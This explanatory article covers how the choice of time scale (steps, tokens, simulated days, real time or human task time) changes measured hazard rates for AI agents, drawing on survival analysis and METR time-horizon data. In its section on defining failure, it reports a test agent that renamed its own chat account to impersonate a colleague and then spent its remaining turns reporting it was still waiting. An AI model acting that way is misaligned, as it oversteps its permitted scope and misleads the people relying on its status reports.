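# Choosing the time scale for AI agent hazard rates: steps, tokens, simulated days or wall-clock time

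## What a hazard rate is and the time scales it can be measured on

The hazard rate of an AI agent is the chance that it fails in the next unit of time, given that it has not failed so far. The concept comes from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long people, machines or anything else last before a particular event. Nineteenth-century insurers developed early forms of it to price policies, according to the US standards institute NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability*, and engineers later applied it to car parts and memory chips.

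An agent has no single obvious measure of time. Time can be measured by the actions the agent takes, the amount of text it processes, the days that pass inside a test environment, the hours on a real clock, or the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. Each measure gives a legitimate hazard rate, but the choice can change which of two agents appears more reliable, and even whether one agent's risk appears to rise or fall as it keeps working.

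### What happens in a run

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls the model writes (such as searching the web, running a program or sending an email) and manages its memory. The scaffold repeatedly sends the model an input, gets back a tool call, executes it and adds the result to the record. One pass through this loop is a step, though studies count steps differently. A run is one continuous deployment or test of an agent, from its start until the agent fails or observation ends.

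Many developers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely people use both words. A test of an agent scores the model and the scaffold together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so a failure rate applies to the pair. When measuring risk, the same model in a new scaffold therefore counts as a new agent.

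Many tests take place in a simulated environment, software that stands in for a shop or an office and responds to the agent's actions. This software can keep its own clock. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents manage a simulated vending-machine business, and each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, regardless of how much real time passes.

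### What counts as failure

NIST leaves the definition of failure in each study to the engineer and the customer. Here failure means the first event of a stated kind, and that kind needs to be defined carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that was told to get the location of some code from a colleague, Alex Turner, and then start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing done.

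When the agent failed depends on what counts as failure. It acted outside the permitted scope when it renamed the account, within the first 17 or so actions, but its failure to deliver a working server came at the end. Such a gap is typical. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. The fault that eventually caused the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. Even before a time scale is chosen, then, a hazard rate for faults would put most of the risk early, while a hazard rate for symptoms on the same logs would put it late.

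Some experiments are designed so that nobody has to judge when the failure happened. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents a 20-step version of the marshmallow test, the psychology experiment in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each step the agent either waits or claims the smaller reward, and the first claim counts as the failure.

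A hazard rate counts only the first failure in each run, because NIST reserves the term for things that fail once and leave the population. For systems that are repaired and keep running, engineers use the rate of occurrence of failures. An agent that makes a small mistake and corrects it has not failed unless the definition of failure includes small mistakes. If the operator resets the agent after a failure, a new run begins.

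### From hazard to survival

NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at this instant but not what it will be at the next. In this analogy, the cumulative hazard is the distance covered, since it adds up all the hazard from the start of the run. The survival function gives the probability that the run has not yet failed at a given point.

On a clock that ticks in whole steps the arithmetic is simple multiplication. To survive *n* steps the agent has to survive each of them, so if the hazard is *h* at every step, the survival probability is

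(1 − *h*)^*n*.

With *h* = 0.001 per step, an agent has a 90.5% chance of getting through 100 steps and a 36.8% chance of getting through 1,000. If the hazard changes from step to step, the chance of getting through all the steps is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) and so on, with one factor for each step.

On a continuous clock, such as real time, there are no separate steps to multiply. The cumulative hazard *H*(*t*) is the area under the hazard curve up to time *t*, and the survival probability is

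e^(−*H*(*t*)).

For small hazards, the two formulas give nearly the same survival probability. A thousand steps at a hazard of 0.001 per step add up to a cumulative hazard of 1, and e^(−1) and 0.999^1000 both round to 36.8%.

A constant hazard has a half-life, the point by which half of all runs have failed. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, the half-life is 693 steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, highlights that under a constant hazard, an agent's chance of surviving the next stretch does not depend on how long it has already survived. An agent that has survived 693 steps still has even odds of surviving the next 693. No other survival curve has this property. If the hazard rises or falls along the chosen scale, the median life at the start does not by itself determine the median life remaining.

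A hazard rate can change during an episode. In the marshmallow experiment, about 6% of agents claimed the reward at the first step and roughly one in six had claimed it by the end, so the hazard averaged well under 1% per step over the other 19 steps. Part of that drop may come from pooling eight models, since the models most prone to claim leave the pool first. A single average hazard for the whole episode would be far too low for the first step and too high for the rest.

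Statisticians call a run censored if it has not failed by the time observation ends. Bogdanov and colleagues collected 84,540 runs, of which 14,025 ended in a claim of the reward. Nearly all the others reached step 20 with the reward unclaimed, so we know only that their failure times lie beyond the end of the test. An analyst who discards censored runs will badly overestimate the hazard. Suppose ten runs start, four fail after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, and the tester stops the other six at 500. The ten runs total 4,000 steps, so if the hazard is constant, the estimate is four failures in 4,000 steps, or 0.001 per step. Without the six censored runs, it would be four failures in 1,000 steps, or 0.004 per step.

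Censored runs carry less information than failed ones. NIST notes that the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures, so five failures among ten units give more information than two among a thousand. Good agents rarely fail, so their hazard rates are hard to measure on any time scale.

### The candidate clocks

A hazard rate can be measured on several time scales. Steps are the most direct, because an agent acts once per step and each action can go wrong. Tokens measure how much text the model has read and written, which can vary enormously from step to step. Simulated days follow the test environment's calendar and remain in wide use. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several recent tests built around a simulated business, including a successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year. Wall-clock time is real elapsed time, including any time the agent spends idle.

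The fifth time scale, human task time, is how long a skilled person would need for the task. It measures the task's difficulty and, unlike the others, does not advance during a run. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR warns against reading its human-time figures as the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A step count follows a single run, whereas a test on human task time compares many tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve from such a test cannot by itself show how the hazard changes within a task.

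Wang and colleagues add other measures of a run's length, such as the number of changes it makes to outside systems (two in the case of the renamed account). Context fill, the share of the context window in use, would be a doubtful time scale because it drops whenever the scaffold trims or summarises old text, and Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, requires that a usage measure never decrease.

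Engineers faced the choice of time scale long before AI agents existed. An aircraft's age can be measured in years, flight hours or landings, and *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) points out that there may be no single plausible scale for its failures. On an ideal scale, equal age would mean equal survival probability, whatever the pattern of use. Until such a scale is found for agents, recording several scales at once takes little effort. Anthropic's published sample test configuration already records turns, tool calls, tokens and response times for every run.

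### Converting one clock into another

What links two clocks is a usage rate, the speed at which one advances against the other. The conversion rule is

hazard per hour = hazard per step × steps per hour,

and the same goes for any other pair of scales. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, about 267 an hour. At that pace a hazard of 0.001 per action becomes 0.267 per hour, which means a 23% chance of failing within the hour. The product is a rate and can exceed 1: at 2,000 steps an hour the same agent has a hazard of 2 per hour and an 86% chance of failing in that time. To get from the rate to the probability one always has to go back through the survival formula.

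NIST gives the example of fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the cumulative hazard at time *t* is (*t*/*s*)^*k*. The shape *k* determines whether the hazard rate falls (below 1), stays constant (at 1) or rises (above 1). For these pumps *k* is 1.5 and *s* is 8,000 hours of use. A driver who uses the pump 800 hours a year puts 4,000 hours on it in five years, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.354 and a 30% chance of failure. A driver who uses an identical pump twice as much reaches 8,000 hours in those five years and faces a 63% chance. The two pumps have the same hazard rate at any given number of hours of use, but the second has a higher hazard rate when time is measured in years.

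If the usage rate is constant, changing the time scale stretches or compresses the survival curve without changing the Weibull shape parameter. If the usage rate drifts, the hazard can change on one time scale while staying constant on another. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.001 per step and takes 40 steps on its first simulated day but only 10 on its hundredth. Its daily risk falls from 3.9% to 1.0%, so it appears to grow more reliable when plotted against simulated days, even though its risk per step is the same. The models in Vending-Bench did use their tools less as the simulated days went by.

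Differences in pace between agents can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each have a constant hazard per step and a steady pace:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per step | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Steps per simulated day | 20 | 60 |
| Steps per real hour | 10 | 60 |
| Chance of failing in a simulated day | 1.98% | 2.96% |
| Chance of failing in a real hour | 1.00% | 2.96% |
| Half-life in steps | 693 | 1,386 |
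| Half-life in simulated days | 35 | 23 |
| Half-life in real hours | 69 | 23 |

A's hazard rate per step is twice B's. But B takes three times as many steps as A in a simulated day, so its rate per simulated day is about 1.5 times A's. It takes six times as many steps in an hour of wall-clock time, so its hourly rate is about three times A's. The ranking per token depends on how much text each agent handles per step, and B's rate is higher if its steps use less than half as many tokens as A's.

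All of these rankings are valid, and which one matters depends on the job. A buyer with a 500-step job should prefer B. If the buyer instead needs a system monitored until Monday, A is the better choice, at least if B's extra steps achieve nothing useful.

People mostly use an agent's hazard rate either to compare agents or to predict weeks of real operation from a test of a few hours. Comparing models, or scaffolds around the same model, requires a time scale on which differences in failure rate reflect reliability rather than just pace. Prediction requires a hazard that follows a known pattern beyond the range of the test, and a usage rate for the real deployment. A week of nonstop work is 1,680 steps for agent A and 10,080 for agent B. If their hazards per step stay the same all week, A has a 19% chance of finishing the week without a failure, and B has a 0.6% chance.

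## What makes one time scale better than another

Car makers have long dealt with the same problem as the one with agents A and B. A car warranty usually limits both age and mileage, because neither alone is enough to tell how worn a car is. A ten-year-old car that has gone 20,000 miles may be in much the same condition as a three-year-old car that has gone 90,000. On an aircraft, years, flight hours and landings each track a different kind of wear, because metal corrodes even when the aircraft is parked, engines wear while they run, and landing gear wears mostly at touchdown. A Leiden dissertation, *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales* (2026), similarly treats time scales in general as proxies for the mechanisms that cause an event.

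The choice of time scale can change a study's conclusions as well as its units. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (2015) compared analyses that time people from birth with analyses that time them from the day they joined a study. Using age without correcting for age at joining gave significantly different estimates of a risk factor's effect, even when the risk factor had very little correlation with age at joining. The estimates were almost always lower. Those two time scales differ only in where they start, while an agent's time scales also run at different speeds.

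### Equal age, equal risk

Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, looked for a single scale that would explain the pattern of failures simply. Duchesne quotes them as saying that a good scale "accounts for as much of the variation as possible, in some sense". If cars break down at widely scattered ages but within a fairly narrow band of mileages, mileage explains more of the variation than age does. A combination of scales may do better still. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh (1993), in *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis*, found weighted sums of several time scales that considerably reduced the relative spread of lifetimes.

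The phrase "in some sense" is too vague, because anyone can narrow the relative spread of lifetimes by applying a nonlinear transformation to the time scale. If cars have a constant hazard per mile, the standard deviation of their lifetimes in miles equals the mean. Measured in the square root of miles, the same lifetimes have a standard deviation of only 52% of their mean, although the transformation adds no information about the cars. A narrow relative spread is a fair test for choosing between weighted sums of the same clocks, but it cannot define a good time scale.

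Duchesne and Lawless use the stricter requirement of an ideal time scale. Write *φ* for an item's age on the scale. The scale is ideal if

Pr(no failure by time *t*, given the whole usage history) = *G*(*φ*),

where *G* is a single decreasing function that applies to every item, however its owner uses it. For the fuel pumps of the previous section, hours of use is an ideal scale and years since purchase is not.

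Duchesne proves from this definition that an item's age at failure, measured on an ideal scale, is statistically independent of how people used the item. A claim that a scale is ideal can therefore be tested and found false. If busy agents fail at systematically lower step counts than less busy ones, steps are not an ideal scale for those agents.

With an ideal scale, one maintenance schedule works for a whole fleet, and a short, intense test can stand in for long, light use. Duchesne gives the example of an electrical component whose failures depend mainly on accumulated voltage-time, so engineers can test it briefly at very high voltage and extrapolate to a customer's normal use. An ideal scale for agents would similarly let someone use a busy afternoon of testing to predict failures in a slow month of work. They would still need to forecast the usage rate, which is why Duchesne says that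 car makers who estimate warranty costs need a model of how people drive.

### Exchange rates between clocks

An ideal scale might depend on every detail of an item's past, which would make it hard to compute. In 1995 the statistician David Oakes introduced a simplifying condition called collapsibility. A model is collapsible if the chance of survival depends only on current totals, such as a car's age and mileage today, and not on how the item reached them. If *y*(*t*) is cumulative usage at time *t*, the survival probability becomes *G*(*φ*(*t*, *y*(*t*))), where *φ* is the ideal scale. In a collapsible model, two 20-year-old aircraft with 30,000 landings each have the same age on the ideal scale, even if one did most of its flying in its first decade.

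The simplest collapsible scale is linear:

*φ* = *β*₀·*t* + *β*₁·*y*(*t*).

One unit of time ages the item as much as *β*₀/*β*₁ units of usage, so the coefficients work as an exchange rate. Duchesne illustrates this with a hypothetical model in which each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day. Somebody aged 50 who has smoked 3,650 packs is then "as old" as a non-smoker of 60. Oakes (2026), in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility*, finds such messages compelling but oversimplified. The exchange rate compares survival chances across a population, which doesn't by itself show that this particular smoker would have had ten more years without the cigarettes.

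For an agent, *t* might be hours elapsed and *y* steps taken. Risk can build up even while the agent does nothing, because passwords expire and the facts in its notes go stale. If the hazard is 0.002 per hour plus 0.001 per step, an hour of waiting adds as much risk as two steps, and twelve hours waiting for a manager's approval add as much as 24 steps.

A multiplicative scale has the form

*φ* = *t*^*β*₀ · *y*(*t*)^*β*₁.

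Here the exchange rate is between percentages. For small changes, 1% more time ages the item as much as *β*₀/*β*₁ percent more usage. In a model of car failures that Duchesne takes from Lawless, Hu and Cao, the exponents are 0.1 for age and 0.9 for mileage, so *φ* depends much more on mileage than on age. Doubling the mileage of a car of a given age multiplies *φ* by 1.87, whereas doubling its age at the same mileage multiplies *φ* by only 1.07.

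On a multiplicative scale, an item that has never been used has an age of zero, even after ten years in a garage. That seems wrong for an agent that waits a week for its first instruction while its access rights lapse. A linear scale handles this case, but its coefficients depend on the units, so a weight for hours against steps can't be used unchanged when time is measured in minutes.

Duchesne, in *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models, Multiple Time Scales*, reports that collapsible models fit several kinds of data quite well, and mentions asbestos miners and residents of a retirement centre. But the assumption is strong and hard to check. Duchesne and Rosenthal (2003), in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models*, describe a general test of it as an open problem. If each car in a dataset covers a constant number of miles a month, its age and mileage together determine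 its entire history, so any model is collapsible. For the same reason, logs from agents that each keep a constant pace cannot be used to test whether the timing of the work matters. That test needs some runs that speed up or slow down partway through.

One can also keep two time scales separate instead of combining them. Carollo, Putter and colleagues (2025), in *Competing risks models with two time scales*, let the hazard vary smoothly over both at once, for example over a cancer patient's age and the time since diagnosis. This avoids having to assume a conversion rate between the scales. However, two patients, or two agents, can no longer be compared on a single measure of age, and estimating a hazard surface takes more observed failures than estimating a curve. Because good agents rarely fail, the need for more failures is likely to be a serious problem.

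### Damage that heals

Duchesne and Rosenthal write that a collapsible model holds only if the damage from time and usage is "cumulative and permanent". Their first argument is that survival probability can never rise over time, but that is true of every lifetime, so it shows little about damage. Their later theorem is more informative. In it, an item fails when its hidden wear first reaches a threshold. If wear never decreases, an item has survived if and only if its current wear is below the threshold. But if wear can decrease, an item now below the threshold may have reached it earlier, so its current wear doesn't show whether it has failed.

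Wrong assumptions, misleading notes and half-finished changes build up in an agent's context and files, somewhat like fatigue in metal. Unlike metal fatigue, this damage can be reversed. The agent may notice a misleading note and delete it, or the scaffold may discard the text that contained it.

Suppose an agent's hazard at each step is 0.00001 times the number of steps since its memory was last clean, and the scaffold cleans the memory every night. If the agent takes 100 steps a day for ten days, it has a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If it takes all 1,000 steps on the first day and then sits idle for nine, its chance is 0.7%. Both runs have the same total steps and days, so no formula that uses only those two totals can be an ideal scale for this agent. An ideal scale still exists, but it must depend on when each cleaning took place.

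Survival analysis has models for things that recover. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews a family of models in which failure occurs when a random process first reaches a boundary. One such process, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, tends to drift back towards an equilibrium level, as body temperature does. The hazard among survivors then eventually levels off, because early setbacks have little remaining effect on those still running. This may describe a self-correcting agent better than a model in which wear only accumulates.

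Recovery does no harm if failures arrive as sudden accidents. Duchesne and Rosenthal consider an item whose hazard depends only on the time and the current pace of use. The model is then collapsible if and only if the hazard has the form

*λ*₀(*t*) + *β* × (current usage rate),

that is, a background hazard plus a fixed amount of risk for each unit of usage. An agent that has the same small chance of emailing the wrong customer at every step fits this description, however many smaller slips it has put right along the way.

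The hourly hazard must depend linearly on pace. If haste makes an agent careless, its hourly hazard might instead be 0.0001 times the square of its steps per hour. The agent then has a 90% chance of surviving ten hours at 10 steps an hour, but an 82% chance if it does 20 steps an hour for five hours and rests for five. Both runs last ten hours and contain 100 steps.

Many agent failures probably fall between pure wear and pure accident, since an early mistake makes a later accident more likely. Duchesne and Rosenthal show that when the hazard of an accident grows in proportion to accumulated wear, a collapsible model requires assumptions that they find unnatural. Wang and colleagues found a long gap between fault and symptom in failed agent runs, which suggests that early mistakes often raise the risk of later accidents. The gap also suggests that faults are more promising to measure than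 symptoms, because a fault's arrival looks more like an accident, whereas a symptom depends on everything the fault has done in the meantime.

### Usage that responds to trouble

Mileage works well as a clock partly because the way a car accumulates miles usually doesn't depend on whether it is about to break down. Duchesne calls a measure external if its path does not depend on when the item will fail. Air pollution, for example, is external to a patient's illness. An internal measure, such as a tyre's tread depth, reflects the item's own condition.

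The definition of an ideal time scale takes the whole usage history as given, so it requires external measures. Suppose drivers who hear a grinding noise leave the car at home for a few weeks. Low mileage is then a sign of approaching failure, and an analyst who treats mileage as an ordinary clock may conclude that driving less causes breakdowns. Duchesne's thesis proposes modeling failure together with the internal measure but leaves such models to later research. Duchesne and Rosenthal also assume that usage evolves independently of wear.

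Real time passes this test because an agent cannot speed up or slow down the clock. Jobs that customers send are also external, at least until the customers notice something is wrong and stop sending them. Steps and tokens are more suspect because the agent largely decides how many to use, and it may take extra steps because it is already failing. A tester can remove part of the problem by setting the workload, for instance by randomly assigning some agents five jobs an hour and others twenty, but the agent still determines how many steps each job takes.

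### Whether the hazard rises or falls

The previous section's example of an agent that slows down showed a constant hazard per step turning into a falling hazard per day. For Weibull lifetimes the effect follows an exact rule. Let the shape be *k* on a usage clock *u*, with cumulative hazard (*u*/*s*)^*k*. If usage grows as a power of real time, so that *u* = *c*·*t*^*m*, then substituting gives

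*H*(*t*) = (*c*·*t*^*m*/*s*)^*k* = (*c*/*s*)^*k* · *t*^(*mk*).

The lifetime is still Weibull in real time, but its shape parameter is *mk*. If the agent works at a steady pace, *m* = 1 and the shape is unchanged. The value of *m* is below 1 if the agent slows down and above 1 if it speeds up.

An agent with shape 1.5 per step and a scale *s* of 1,000 steps might slow down over time, so that it has taken 100 steps after one day, 200 after four and 1,000 after a hundred (*m* = 0.5). Its shape in days is then 0.75. Between its 100th and 1,000th steps, its hazard per step more than triples, from about 0.0005 to 0.0015, but its risk of failing within the day falls from 3.1% on the first day to 0.75% on the hundredth. An engineer would therefore conclude from the same log that the agent is deteriorating if they plot failures against steps, but becoming more reliable if they plot them against days.

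Finding an ideal scale would not settle whether the hazard rises with age. If *φ* is ideal then so is *φ*², because runs of equal age on one scale are of equal age on the other. But a hazard that rises on *φ* with a Weibull shape of 1.5 falls on *φ*², where the shape is 0.75. Whether the hazard rises has a definite answer only in a unit that matters for its own sake, such as an action taken or a day of service.

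A constant hazard by itself shows very little about the clock, though it does let one number describe a whole run. For any continuous lifetime, one can use the cumulative hazard *H* as the clock. The survival probability at age *H* is then e^(−*H*), which is the curve for a constant hazard of 1. The fuel pumps, whose hazard rises with use, have a constant hazard if one measures their lives in (hours/8,000)^1.5, but they wear out just as before. Duchesne uses the same method to prove that an ideal scale always exists, by defining age as the cumulative hazard for each usage history.

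A constant hazard per step for a single agent working at a single pace does not establish steps as the right time scale. Finding the same hazard per step in runs at very different paces would be much better evidence. A rising hazard per step does not count against steps, provided it rises along the same curve in every run.

### Processor time and natural units

Software engineers also debated the choice of time scale in the 1970s. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), every model of software failures up to 1975 used calendar time, and the results did not generalize well. Norman Schneidewind found that the best-fitting distribution varied from project to project. In Martin Shooman's model, a key parameter depended on how the project's staffing changed over time.

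John Musa of Bell Labs proposed measuring a program's age by execution time, the time a processor spends running it. He did so mainly because the stress that brings out failures comes from running the program. Musa and Ackerman (1989) write in *Quantifying Software Validation* that "a piece of software that is never executed never fails." A calendar month might contain two hours of execution or two hundred, so failures per month depend on how people use the program as well as on its quality. Lyu reports that separating the two made reliability models much simpler and their predictions better.

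The evidence for switching from calendar time to execution time was fairly good, though much of it came from Musa, who developed the theory. In *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (1979), Musa checked most of the theory's assumptions against data from real projects, and in *Software Reliability Modeling* he counted more than 20 systems on which people had tested the model. Lyu also cites supporting work by other researchers and considers the superiority of execution time well established for models of software under repair. Many published models still continued to use calendar time.

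Musa's reasoning is a strong argument for counting an agent's work instead of days, but it gives no reason to expect a constant hazard per unit of work. In the simplest of Musa and Ackerman's models, the expected number of failures is proportional to execution time. This requires an unchanging program and inputs that arrive at random from a fixed mix, which they call the operational profile. An agent's inputs do not arrive like that, because much of what it reads at each step results from its own earlier actions. Failure rates fall in Musa's other models because engineers repair a fault after each failure, so these are rates for repaired systems and do not show that the hazard rate falls within a single run.

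Because managers still needed dates, *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) first estimates how much execution time a reliability goal will take and then converts that into calendar time. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, testers have seen 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time over 73 days, and they want to get down to 0.05 failures per processor hour. The model's most likely estimate is another 4.93 processor hours, which it converts into 3.28 days. At the average pace up to then, about nine minutes of processor time a day, those hours would have taken some 33 days, about ten times the forecast. Presumably the forecast is so much shorter because few failures remain, so testing no longer has to wait for repairs. The second stage therefore needs a proper model of the pace rather than the past average, and for agents this could easily be harder than estimating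 execution time.

The same example also converts the failure rate measured in testing to the rate expected in operation. Testers avoid repeating similar cases, so an hour of testing puts a program under more stress than an hour of ordinary use. Musa and Ackerman set this "testing compression" at a factor of two, so they expect half the measured failure rate in operation. Even a good time scale will mislead if each unit of time is more demanding in testing than in operation. Musa saw no practical way to find the factor except to take it from a similar project.

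Processor time is also flawed because it depends on the processor, as Musa and Ackerman acknowledge. A program moved to a machine that is twice as fast does twice the work, and fails twice as often, in each processor hour. Likewise, an agent would seem to become less reliable if its model ran on faster chips.

Musa's later teaching avoids this. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) defines reliability over either time or "natural units", such as telephone calls, transactions, queries or pages of output. Its running example is a call-forwarding service that may fail at most 200 times per million calls. The telephone network accounts for 95 of these failures, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves 100 for the new software. The subtraction works only because every rate is per million calls. A developer could divide an agent's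 failure allowance between model, scaffold and outside tools in the same way, as long as all three rates are per job or all three are per hour.

Shape of Code's *The units of measurement for software reliability* (2024) gives more recent examples, including failures per document for a word processor and failures per million lines translated for a compiler. Customers can understand these numbers without knowing anything about processors. Lyu, however, regards natural units as approximations for when execution time is unavailable, and objects to counting successful runs because runs can differ widely in length. This objection hardly matters for telephone calls, which make roughly similar demands on a switch. But one agent job may take three steps and the next three thousand, so a failure rate per job is of little use until someone has measured how big the jobs are.

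## Human task time: the scale behind published half-lives

Timing people on a task is one way to measure its size before an agent starts it. METR does this for its "time horizons", and other researchers have since used METR's data to calculate half-lives and hazard rates for AI agents.

### How METR builds a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

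To build it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took to check that the task works. It then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task, marks each run as a success or a failure, and fits the curve

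*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *S*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve *S*(*t*) is log-logistic.

By May 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 paper.

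The 27 hours are human task time. The agent usually works for much less time, largely because agents take fewer actions than people. METR does not report how long its agents take, since that depends on the company serving the model and on the setup. Converting a hazard per human hour into a hazard per step or per real hour requires knowing how many steps or real hours the agent uses per human hour. Even the Weibull shape may differ between time scales, since it changes when that rate drifts during the task.

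The data also lack failure times. METR's curve uses only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that went wrong in its first minute counts the same as one that went wrong in its last. Any change in the hazard rate during a run therefore has to be inferred from a single pass-or-fail result per run.

### A half-life in human minutes

Toby Ord's 2025 essay on half-lives treats METR's success curve as a survival curve, with time measured in the minutes a human would take. A constant hazard per human minute fitted the data about as well as the log-logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. On this model, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

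The constant-hazard model also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

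Ord suggests that risk builds up per human minute, even though no human is involved in the run, because human time stands in for the number of subtasks. Suppose a task is a long chain of subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and each has the same independent chance of going wrong. Then the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of subtasks, and tasks with more subtasks also take people longer. The subtasks need not be equal in size. An hour-long task could be six ten-minute pieces, or one of twenty minutes and forty of one minute, and the total risk would be the same.

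Human time is a rough proxy for how difficult a task is for an AI. Ord notes that AI models fail at some spatial reasoning that people can do in seconds, but quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person a very long time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small rise between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per human minute, which would give a 30-minute task 15 times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute task.

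### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. Zhao reports shape parameters of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Because these are below 1, the hazard rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and more steeply for humans than for agents.

In February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind after the refit because every model had a Weibull shape significantly below 1. A better fit alone would have been less convincing, since a constant hazard is a special case of the Weibull and the more flexible curve had to fit at least as well. Ord puts the shape at about 0.6 for most agents. It changed little as models improved over the years, though newer models had a lower hazard throughout.

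The difference matters most far from the 50% point. An agent with a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of two hours has a 6% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its 99% horizon is 104 seconds. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, its chance on the eight-hour task rises to 20%, but its 99% horizon falls to about six seconds.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one, which fitted slightly better. The two are similar over most of the data, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. In the example above, the log-logistic curve would give a 99% horizon of about two minutes instead of six seconds. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a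 few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a usable figure from these curves.

### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

Ord's 2025 essay had already pointed out a problem with reading these curves as hazards. People's success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20% there. This may be because people are good at fixing their mistakes, or because the curve pools people of different ability, which can produce a falling hazard even if no individual has one. A footnote adds that pooling tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

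Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per human hour, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per human hour.

| Human time for the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.5% | 36.8% | 63.6% |
| 2 hours | 81.9% | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| 4 hours | 67.0% | 1.8% | 34.4% |
| 8 hours | 44.9% | 0.03% | 22.5% |

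No task in the example has a falling hazard, but the hazard would appear to fall if the last column were read as the survival curve of a single process. The agent would seem to have a 36% chance of failing in the first hour, but only a 10% chance of failing in the ninth if it got that far. At eight hours almost all the successes are on easy tasks, so the curve there mostly reflects their low hazard.

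Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with *β* of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. For the log-logistic curve, *β* is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at this threshold, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

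The hazard within each task could even be rising. Survival analysts call a hidden multiplier on an item's hazard its frailty. Here the items are tasks, and a task's frailty is its difficulty for the agent. Zhao assumes that all tasks have the same Weibull shape *k* but different frailties, and that the mix of frailties is the same at every task length. A fitted shape of 0.6 is then compatible with every *k* from 0.6 upwards, so the same curve could come from a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises steeply within each task.

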